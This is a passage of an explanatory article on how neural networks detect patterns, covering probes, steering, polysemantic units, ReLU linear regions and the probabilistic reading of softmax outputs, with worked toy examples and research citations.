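# How neural networks detect patterns: geometric and probabilistic interpretations

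## What a network computes, and what counts as a pattern

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. These networks sort photographs, transcribe speech and, as language models, predict the next word of a text. These tasks require the output to depend on regularities in the input, such as the loop and stem that make a 9, or the plural noun that calls for *are* rather than *is*. Engineers can look up every number in a trained network and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but often cannot tell which regularities the network detects.

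Most explanations of how a neural network detects patterns interpret its arithmetic through geometry or probability. Geometric accounts treat the input and every intermediate result as points in a space with many dimensions, and describe patterns by how the network divides or arranges that space. Probabilistic accounts treat the numbers the network computes as degrees of confidence about the right label, the next word or the hidden process that produced a text.

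### Layers, points and scores

A network is a chain of layers. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes it as f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each function takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each number in the new list comes from one unit. The unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

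a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Because a linear function of a linear function is also linear, a hundred layers without the nonlinear step would be equivalent to one. The nonlinear step makes each unit in the first layer inactive on one side of a flat boundary in the input space and active on the other.

The same chapter describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 axes. Two images that differ in only a few pixels lie close together in this space. The network has one hidden layer of 512 units. Their activations for a given image form its activation vector, which is a point in the layer's 512-axis activation space. Distances and angles in both spaces obey the formulas of ordinary geometry. The output layer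 has ten units, one for each digit, and produces ten raw scores, or logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. After training, the network gave the correct digit the highest probability for 97.0% of the test images.

Modern language models are transformers. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts each one off as a vector. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, which is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the residual stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between token positions. The other part, the MLP block, works on one position at a time with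 weighted sums and a nonlinear function, much as the digit network does.

### How training sets the weights

The digit network has 407,050 weights and biases, and no person chose any of them. The weights start at random values. The training program runs a batch of 128 images through the network and measures the error between the outputs and the correct labels. It then works out, for every weight w, how the error would change if w changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

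w ← w − η · ∂error/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and five passes through the 60,000 training images take about 2,300 steps. The error concerns only the output. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning, points out that the training examples specify what the output layer must produce, but not what the other layers must do. Barez and colleagues similarly write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

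What this freedom leads to is visible even in a tiny network. *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes the rule "if x then y, else z", with all three either true (1) or false (0), and first builds a network for it by hand. One hidden unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y are both true. The other computes max(0, −x + z), which is 1 only when x is false and z is true. Each unit has an obvious meaning, and the output combines the two. Gradient descent, starting from random weights, found something else:

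h₁ = max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = max(0, 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

This network also follows the rule, with an error of at most about 1%. But h₁ is now positive in every case except when x is false and z is true, where it falls to practically zero, and the output layer gives it a negative weight. The network has no unit that switches on to signal "not x, and z". Another training run can give quite different weights.

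### Three meanings of "detect"

"The network detects X" can mean at least three things. X may be *readable*, meaning that someone could work out from the network's activations whether X is present. The network may be *selective* for X, a stronger condition, meaning that some part of its activations, such as a single unit, responds only to X. Or X may be *causal*, meaning that a change in X, or in the network's internal representation of X, changes the output.

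An invented example shows how they differ. A classifier decides whether a photograph contains a cow, and nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. Its last hidden layer has three units, which for simplicity are either 0 or 1. Unit g is 1 when the photograph contains grass, unit a when it contains a cow or a leather sofa, and unit b when it contains a cow or a dalmatian. The logit for "cow" is 5g + 0.2a + 0.2b − 2.5, and the classifier answers "cow" when the logit is above zero.

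| Photograph | g | a | b | a + b | Logit for "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Cow on a beach | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2.1 |
| Empty meadow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Leather sofa | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Dalmatian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.3 |

Cows are readable here because a + b is 2 for both cows and at most 1 for everything else, but no unit is selective for them. The network's answer barely depends on cows. Removing the cow from the meadow lowers the logit only from 2.9 to 2.5, so the answer is still "cow", and the network fails to recognise the cow on the beach. The answer depends on grass, for which unit g is selective. If we add a fourth unit that is on only for cows and give it an output weight of zero, cows are still readable and now have a selective unit, but no answer changes. Testing the network on more photographs from the same farms would reveal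 none of this, because grass predicts cows almost perfectly in those photographs.

### Probes and steering

Researchers test for readability with a linear probe. They run labelled inputs through the trained network, record the activation vector h at some layer, and train a separate linear classifier on those vectors. Training looks for weights v and a constant c such that v·h + c is positive when X is present and negative when it is absent, and it leaves the network unchanged. For the cow classifier, weights of 0, 1 and 1 on g, a and b, with c = −1.5, classify all five photographs correctly. This probe would misclassify a dalmatian on a leather sofa, because a probe is only as good as the examples used to train it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate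 from one layer to the next.

A good probe score can mislead, because the probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task on its own. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed to address this, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and distrust any probe that does well on those too. Even a probe that passes this check does not show that the network needs the property. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes scored highly on properties that the model did not need for its task.

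Researchers use steering to address the causal question. They add a chosen vector to the activation vector in the middle of a run, so that h becomes h + αv. They then let the remaining layers finish and compare the outputs. In the beach photograph, raising g from 0 to 1 lifts the logit from −2.1 to 2.9 and flips the answer. Raising a and b by the same amount adds only 0.4, and the answer stays the same. Two related methods are ablation, which sets part of the vector to zero or to its average, and patching, which overwrites part of it with values from a run on another input. A successful intervention establishes one route to the output, but there may be others. For example, Barez and colleagues note that other structures in a language model may carry refusal besides the direction that moves the model towards or away from refusing a request.

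Real networks also show a gap between what a probe can read from the activations and what affects the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which treats the patches of an image as tokens and takes its answer from one extra summary token. They trained it further to count black shapes on a grid, until it made no errors. They then ran it on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape erased, and pasted the activations at the shape both pictures share from the first run into the second. In the middle layers this changed the count from 1 to 2, even though probes on such patches recovered the count poorly. In the final layers the probes were over 90% accurate, but the same transplant had no effect. The final-layer result is partly due to the design, since information that stays in the patches after the last exchange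 between tokens cannot reach the answer. The middle-layer result is more surprising, because a researcher who relied on probes would have overlooked activations that could still change the count. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of simple artificial images.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split within a single layer. The study broke activations into many components and ranked them by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only by probe weight.

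### Why single units are poor candidates

Selectivity is harder to establish. The obvious place to look for it is in single units, and some do seem selective. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports seven checks on units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Images optimised to excite such a unit contain curves, as do the photographs that excite it most. Artificial curves also excite it, whereas straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly. As a curve rotates, the unit's response fades while that of the unit for the next orientation grows. The unit's incoming weights implement a method for detecting curves, later units that detect curved shapes use its output, and weights set by hand to implement the same method behave much like the originals. Even with this evidence, *Zoom In* claims only that anything else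 that excites these units must do so rarely or weakly.

Many units fail much easier checks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit from a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. Olah and colleagues studied a comparable unit, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images optimised to excite it contain recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a blend of the three. This let them rule out the、possibility that the unit detects one subtle quality common to all three, as shine might be common to noses and poles.

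Such a unit is called *polysemantic*. Dreyer and colleagues found more of them in another image classifier, ResNet50, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In the language model GPT2-Medium, Black and colleagues show a unit that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per unit among the units they inspected in a small language model. The essay also cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single units in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units.

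Polysemantic units make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, Olah and colleagues observe, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. A leading explanation for polysemantic units is that networks store more properties than they have units, so properties must share units. In the residual stream, there is a simpler reason to expect little meaning from a single coordinate. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the axes of that activation space some special status, but no comparable operation acts on the residual stream, so one set of axes there is as good as any other.

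Recent work has made the case against units less one-sided. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, needs to make a verb agree with its subject. When they held all but about 200 of the units in its MLP blocks at their average activations, the model's preference for the right verb form was almost unchanged. A small set of units is evidently enough for such a task, but this doesn't show whether each unit has one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared how easy it is to interpret units and the artificial components that researchers train to replace them. Units were about as easy to interpret at their highest activations, but clearly harder over their full range.

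The number of meanings a unit has also depends on how the observer sorts its inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined units in the language model GPT-2 that respond to one word form, and found that 67.3% of them did not distinguish between the word's senses. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money has two unrelated meanings if the observer sorts by topic, but one if they sort by spelling. There is no similar way to count dog noses and metal poles as one meaning.

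Researchers have therefore looked for patterns elsewhere and arrived at five views. Patterns might lie in the flat-sided regions into which the units together divide the input space, or in the probabilities at the output. They might lie in directions in activation space, each a fixed mixture of many units, or in curved shapes within that space. Finally, they might lie in beliefs about the hidden causes of the input. These beliefs are probabilities that the position of an activation vector encodes.

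## The view that a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions

ReLU units switch on and off at flat boundaries, which together divide a network's input space into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant). On this view, a network detects a pattern by placing inputs that contain it in regions where the right function applies. This description is mathematically exact for ReLU networks, which is rare among accounts of network internals, but the regions may not correspond to anything a person would call a pattern.

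### Seven regions from three units

Exclusive-or is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single affine function follows it. For any affine function g, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(1,0) + g(0,1), whereas exclusive-or needs 0 on the left and 2 on the right. A network with three ReLU units does follow the rule:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

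The units switch on and off at the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines cut the plane into seven regions. Each region has a code with one digit per unit, 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Code | Region | f on the region |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
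| 101 | x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 011 | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

The missing code, 001, would require two negative numbers with a sum above 1. Region 110 is a triangle, and the other six stretch to infinity. The functions of neighboring regions agree where the regions meet, so the output is continuous, though its slope can change there.

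The inputs (0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) both give an output of 0.5. However, (0.3, 0.2) lies in the triangle, where f = x₁ + x₂, so raising either coordinate raises the output. The input (0.8, 0.7) lies in region 111, where f = 2 − x₁ − x₂, so raising either coordinate lowers it. The output alone does not distinguish the two cases, but the region's function gives the exact effect of any change to the input that stays inside the region.

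### Deeper layers and exact explanations

The outputs of the first layer are affine only within a region, so the boundary of a second-layer unit is straight inside each region and can bend where it crosses into the next. If we add a second-layer unit ReLU(f − 0.5) to the exclusive-or network, its boundary is the set of points where f = 0.5. This is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 in the triangle, x₁ = 0.5 in region 100, and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in region 111. The whole boundary is two separate bent lines, with the inputs where f > 0.5 between them. It passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, which makes 13 regions, whereas four straight lines could make at most 11.

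If the output layer gives the new unit a weight of zero, the plane has 13 codes but still only seven affine functions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) therefore distinguishes activation regions, which have one code each, from linear regions, which have one affine function each. An activation region is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region can combine several activation regions, so it need not be convex. For typical weights, a network has nearly as many linear regions as activation regions.

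Balestriero and Baraniuk gave this picture a general form in 2018 by connecting networks to splines, which are functions pieced together from simpler ones. As Black and colleagues explain, a ReLU unit is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and w·x + b. Taking the maximum selects the right function without any need to look up the region first. A layer is a list of such maxima, and a network is a chain of layers. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, write the result as

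f(x) = Σ_ω (A_ω x + b_ω) · 1[x ∈ ω]

The sum runs over all regions ω, and the last factor is 1 if x lies in ω and 0 otherwise, so only the term for the region containing x remains.

A closed formula gives A_ω and b_ω for any input. OpenBox, the method Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) present in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, records which units are on, sets the weights leaving the other units to zero, and multiplies the resulting weight matrices together. At (0.8, 0.7) all three units of the exclusive-or network are on. The slopes are 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the constant is −2·(−1) = 2, as in the table. In a classifier a softmax follows, so each region has its own linear classifier, whose weights give exactly how much each input counts for or against each answer. Other methods only approximate this. LIME, for example, fits a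 simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

Chu and colleagues also promise consistency, since all inputs in a region share one explanation. This consistency doesn't extend across a region's boundary, where an exact explanation can reverse between two almost identical inputs with the same output. For example, the exclusive-or network outputs 0.99 at both (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51), but its slopes are (1, 1) at the first point and (−1, −1) at the second. How often this happens depends on how densely the regions are packed.

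### How many regions there are

For one layer the count is a classical result. If m units have boundaries in general position (no two parallel, and no unusual coincidences where they cross), they divide an n-dimensional input space into

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For three lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When there are no more units than input dimensions, every code occurs and the sum is 2^m. The digit network with 512 hidden units and 784 pixels would thus have 2^512 regions, or about 10^154, though most of that space contains nothing that looks like a digit.

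Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. Take a layer of two units that computes g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5). Between 0 and 1, g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. A second copy of the layer folds it again. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 1,024 linear pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer could produce only 21. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) summarises the general results, including those Montúfar and colleagues published in 2014. The maximum number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of layers and with the input dimension, but only as a power of the width.

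Few settings of the weights come close to the maximum. The folding network works because each layer's output sweeps across the whole interval that the next layer folds, and random weights seldom line up so well. Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound on the average number of regions when the weights and biases come from a random distribution. Inside a sufficiently large cube of input space, for a network with N units and n inputs (N at least n),

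average number of regions ÷ volume of the cube ≤ (T·N)^n / n!

The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. According to a further heuristic argument, the average count over the whole space is at most about N^n/n!, which is also roughly the count for one wide layer.

Along a straight line through the input space, the code changes only where a unit's incoming sum crosses its threshold. For one unit to create many regions, its sum must cross the threshold many times, which requires very steep or closely coordinated responses. Random weights rarely produce such responses, and gradient descent seems to have trouble finding them.

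Hanin and Rolnick checked this by counting regions during training on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. On a plane, n = 2, so the heuristic predicts N²/2 regions, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The counts started close to the prediction, dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data. They then tried to raise the count by scrambling the labels, which a network of 96 units had to memorise. Along lines through the input space, the count stayed near 96, with slightly more regions when there was more to memorise. In another test, networks of the same size memorised random labels for points in a plane. The count started at about 4,600 and grew by no more than a small factor, until the task became so hard that training failed.

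The theorem does not guarantee this for trained networks, because T could grow during training. The evidence for those networks comes from experiments on small ones. The number of regions is also small only relative to the exponential maximum. The bound still has the input dimension as its exponent, which cannot be seen by counting regions only along lines and planes.

### How the regions fit together

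Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, studied which regions touch, information that a count of regions leaves out. They treated the arrangement as a graph, with a node for each region and a link between any two that share a face. Crossing a face flips one digit of the region's code. Their algorithm starts from one region and checks, for every unit, whether flipping its digit gives the code of an existing region. It repeats this for each new region until it finds no more.

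The algorithm found 5.03 million regions on average for a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, trained on artificial clusters of points. The 64 units could have 2^64 codes, or about 18 billion billion. The formula for a single layer gives 8.3 million regions for 64 units. The deep network therefore had fewer regions than a shallow one of the same size, which fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that depth adds little in practice.

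Gaines and Bi proved that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a region in a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. They did this by removing one unit at a time, starting from the last layer, and counting the regions and faces that merge. In the exclusive-or network, each of the three lines has three segments, so the regions share nine edges. Each edge counts once for the region on either side, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, against a limit of 4. A grid of squares reaches the limit exactly. In the network with 5.03 million regions, the average was 9.80 against a limit of 10.

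Gaines and Bi also bounded the number of faces one must cross to get between the two most distant regions. With ℓ layers of at most m units, it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 units, the bound is 83,521, but the measured distance was only about 71 crossings with five inputs and 76 with four. These figures are rough because they are midpoints between an upper and a lower estimate. For one layer of 16 units and five inputs, the same procedure gave 23, although the true maximum is at most 16. Even so, any two of the millions of regions are probably fewer than a hundred crossings apart.

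Gaines and Bi trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and Californian house prices. For the two image tasks, they analysed only the last few layers. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, the upper limit on the average in this graph. They leave the reason open, but size may be part of it, since a large region would tend both to contain more data and to touch more neighbours. For the photographs and the house prices, they had to stop the search after 8 million regions, so the comparison there is with regions near the starting point.

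In both image tasks, regions containing data were also unbounded more often than regions in general. An affine function can grow without limit on an unbounded region, which is one way a classifier can become overconfident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

### How training moves the regions

If regions are related to what a network detects, training should arrange them to reflect the task. Humayun and colleagues looked for such an arrangement by measuring *local complexity*, the density of unit boundaries around an input. They placed points close to the input, along 25 perpendicular directions, and counted the units that were on at some of these points and off at others.

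In most of their experiments, the density fell, then rose around the training data until the network fitted them, then fell again. For a network with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps. The density also fell around random points, so it was unclear where the boundaries had gone. Humayun and colleagues therefore computed the exact regions on a plane through three training images. The boundaries had crowded around the decision boundary, where the network's output changes from one digit to another, leaving large regions around the images. The researchers call this *region migration*. The added unit in the exclusive-or network is an extreme case, because its boundary is the decision boundary if outputs above 0.5 count as "yes".

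Region migration coincided with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. On CIFAR10, a standard image classifier called ResNet18 began to resist them after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 it classified them almost as well as ordinary images. Large regions around the data are a plausible explanation, because the network's function then changes little across the inputs that a small alteration can produce. The experiments mostly show that the two changes occur together, with the fall in region density starting first.

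The "always" in the paper's title is too strong. The networks in the main experiments lacked batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training. When Humayun and colleagues added it, robustness to adversarial examples arrived much later or not at all. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the density kept rising. They showed mathematically that batch normalisation pulls boundaries towards the training data. They had no theory of why migration starts so late, even though a spline that must bend sharply at the decision boundary would do best with its pieces concentrated there.

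Patel and Montúfar supplied part of a theory. They add a little random noise to every bias and define local complexity as the average density of boundaries over the data. A unit contributes to it when its incoming sum is close to its threshold and changes steeply with the input. They prove that, apart from small error terms, the average steepness of the network's output over the data cannot exceed a multiple of local complexity. Low complexity therefore makes the output flat around the data, so attacks that follow the output's slope have little slope to follow. But the multiple grows with the steepness of the later layers, which changes during training, so a fall in complexity need not make the output proportionally flatter. The paper also links low complexity to small weights and to layers that represent the data in few dimensions. The timing of the fall in complexity is still an open problem.

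De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, see region migration as one sign of a general pattern: a network first fits its data and then slowly discards detail. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 96. Its training error fell to zero after about 5,000 steps, but it generalised to new examples only after about 100,000. They measured how much information a hidden layer kept about the input but did not track the regions, so their results support a late second phase without showing that regions drive it.

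### Whether regions carry meaning

Black and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect regions to recognisable patterns. They treated the activation vectors at one layer as inputs to the rest of the network, so the later layers divide that layer's activation space into polytopes. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one unit and usually have similar affine functions. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar functions. They tested three predictions of this proposal on the image classifier InceptionV1 and, in part, on the language model GPT2-small.

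Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning. To find such groups, they clustered activation vectors and looked at the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. Clustering the on/off codes also worked, even though a code does not record how strongly a unit is active. In GPT2-small, one cluster of codes contained decimal points in numbers, another contained spans of time, and a third contained both "http" and "https".

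This is weak support for polytopes in particular. Networks compute nearly smooth functions, so nearby activation vectors will tend to have similar meanings under almost any theory. Black and colleagues expected any clustering method that groups nearby points to succeed. They did not report what percentage of clusters had a single meaning, and some clusters were hard to name. For example, they labelled one "words followed by commas" and added, with a question mark, that it might be about pronouns.

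The same experiments also produced evidence for the rival view. Black and colleagues used a standard factorisation method to extract 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT2-small. Most had a single meaning, although the researchers had expected that even these might change meaning from one polytope to the next. A similar test on InceptionV1 gave the same result. Some directions evidently keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. Describing these directions in terms of polytopes adds complexity but little information.

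Another prediction was that training puts more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, on the reasoning that networks need nonlinear steps to keep features that share dimensions from interfering. Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between pairs of images by counting the digits in which their codes differed and dividing by the distance between their activation vectors. The density was lower within a class than between classes. An untrained network showed no such difference, so the difference comes from training and not from how the images are distributed. It grew towards the output, where activations relate more to class and less to lines and textures.

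This is the best evidence that regions reflect meaning, but the effect is small. The difference is statistically significant (p is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), yet the two averages are so close that the chart's axis starts at 80% to make the gap visible. Most boundaries in InceptionV1 evidently do not separate classes. Batch normalisation may be partly responsible, since Black and colleagues used a version of InceptionV1 that includes it, and Humayun and colleagues found that it hinders migration.

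The measure also has a flaw. Gaines and Bi point out that comparing codes misses any boundary that the path crosses twice. In the exclusive-or network with the added unit, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) have the codes 1100 and 1110, which differ in one digit, but any route between them must cross boundaries three times: into the band where f exceeds 0.5, over the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and out of the band. Counting crossings directly would have been a better test. Black and colleagues came closer to this when they moved gradually from one image's activation vector to another's and measured the density along the way. The density tended to peak in the middle, where the predicted class changes most, but they describe the trend as relatively weak.

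Black and colleagues' last prediction was that lengthening an activation vector would change what it represents where the vector crosses many polytope boundaries. The boundaries would then mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning. When the researchers lengthened InceptionV1's activation vector for a photograph of a cougar, the network changed its answer to "cheetah", although lengthening a vector should not change what it represents if direction stands for a feature and length for its strength.

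The results supported this only when the vector was shrunk. As it shrank, it met a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. This shell appeared in every direction that Black and colleagues tried, including random ones, but only in trained networks. As the vector grew, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class kept changing. The researchers concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range.

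The exclusive-or network offers a possible explanation. When the input (0.3, 0.2) is multiplied by a growing factor t, the output f is 0.5 at t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and falls back to 0.5 at t = 3. If the network answers "yes" when f is above 0.5, its answer changes at t = 1 and t = 3, both in the interior of a region. The point crosses from the triangle into region 111 at t = 2, where the answer is "yes" on both sides. A ReLU network applies one affine function throughout each region, but that function can cross the threshold anywhere in the region. Class changes can therefore occur far from any boundary, and the prediction overstated the boundaries' role.

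### Too many regions, and not always flat

The network with 5.03 million regions has only 912 weights and biases in its hidden layers. An affine function of five inputs takes six numbers, so listing every region's function for even one output would take about 30 million numbers. The list would be exact but far longer than the network it was meant to explain. Real image classifiers and language models have many more units and dimensions, so nobody could write out all their regions.

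Grouping similar codes makes the list shorter, but a cluster assigns each input to only one group, and a photograph may contain a dog, a lawn, a fence and a shadow at once. Representing 20 independent yes-or-no properties would take about a million clusters, one for each combination, but only 20 directions. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They found no way to break a network's regions down into separately understandable parts, and they were unsure whether the benefits of the approach outweighed its drawbacks. They suggested combining the two views by looking for a set of reusable components in the codes.

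Many current networks also have no exact regions to count. Language models often use smooth functions such as GELU in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies the incoming sum z by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so a unit has no sharp point at which it switches on. At z = 3 its output is almost exactly 3, as with ReLU, but at z = 0.1 it is about 0.054 instead of 0.1. Balestriero and Baraniuk extended their theory to smooth functions by replacing each on/off digit with a probability, so that the network blends the affine functions of different regions.

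The blurring seems to matter little for the broad picture. Humayun and colleagues found similar training phases in GELU networks when they counted sign changes in z, and the codes that Black and colleagues clustered in GPT2-small also came from GELU units. But the exact results do not carry over. Gaines and Bi state that their theorems have no immediate implications for smooth functions, and OpenBox's formula requires piecewise affine units.

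Attention is a more serious obstacle. It computes a weighted average, p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, of vectors from different token positions. The weights p come from a softmax over scores, and each score is a product of activations at two positions. Both p and v depend on the text, so attention multiplies one varying quantity by another, and the result is generally not affine on any region, however small. A transformer would lack flat-sided regions even if all its other units were ReLUs.

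Black and colleagues left open how to extend polytopes to attention. In language models, researchers have mostly applied the idea to the MLP blocks. Some have since described activation space with overlapping Gaussian regions, which have no edges, instead of flat-sided ones.

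## The view that a network computes a probability distribution

Transformers lack flat-sided regions, but like the digit network, they end with logits and a softmax. On the probabilistic view, the resulting numbers estimate how likely each answer is given the input, and a network detects a pattern when the pattern's presence shifts the estimate in the right direction. The mathematics of training gives good reason to expect such estimates, but their accuracy in practice depends on the kind of training and on how far the input is from the training data.

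### From scores to probabilities

For logits z₁ to z_K, softmax gives answer k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing by the sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result, because only the differences matter. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or log-odds:

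zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ)

With only two answers, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. The cow classifier's logit of 2.9 for a cow on grass becomes a probability of 0.95, and its logit of 2.5 for an empty meadow becomes 0.92.

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, so even an untrained network's output has the form of a probability distribution. If the output can be meaningfully interpreted as probabilities, that is because of how the network was trained.

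### Why training favours true probabilities

Training a classifier or language model usually minimizes an error called cross-entropy. For one example, the error is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. With the three probabilities above, the error is 0.41 if the first answer is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The sum of these errors over the training set is minus the logarithm of the product of all the q's, so the weights with the lowest total error are those that make the observed answers most probable. Statisticians call these weights the maximum likelihood solution.

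Suppose that a certain context continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. If p stands for these true probabilities and q for the network's, the average error is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. No network can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In this example the entropy is 0.611. A network that gives "tea" 90% has an average error of 0.765, and one that gives it 50% has an error of 0.693. Only a network that gives it exactly 70% reaches 0.611.

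Gradient descent reaches this balance through many small pushes on the "tea" logit. Each push is upwards and proportional to 1 − q when "tea" is correct, and downwards and proportional to q when "coffee" is correct. At q = 0.7, seventy upward pushes of 0.3 cancel thirty downward pushes of 0.7.

The ideal minimiser is therefore the true conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each answer given the input. Bridle (1990) and Richard and Lippmann (1991) set out this interpretation of network outputs. It depends on having enough data, a network flexible enough to represent the distribution, and training that finds the right weights.

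The first assumption fails for language. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, with a finite training set, the error is lowest when the outputs equal the observed frequencies. But most passages longer than a few dozen words occur only once, so the observed frequency of the word that followed is 100%. A language model that reached this minimum would memorize its training text perfectly but predict other text poorly.

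### How closely language models match their data

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured how close real models come to this minimum. Izzo used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and a public training set. For about 84,000 contexts from that set, chosen to cover a wide range of lengths and frequencies, he counted which tokens followed and compared their frequencies with the models' probabilities. He used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If one distribution gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2.

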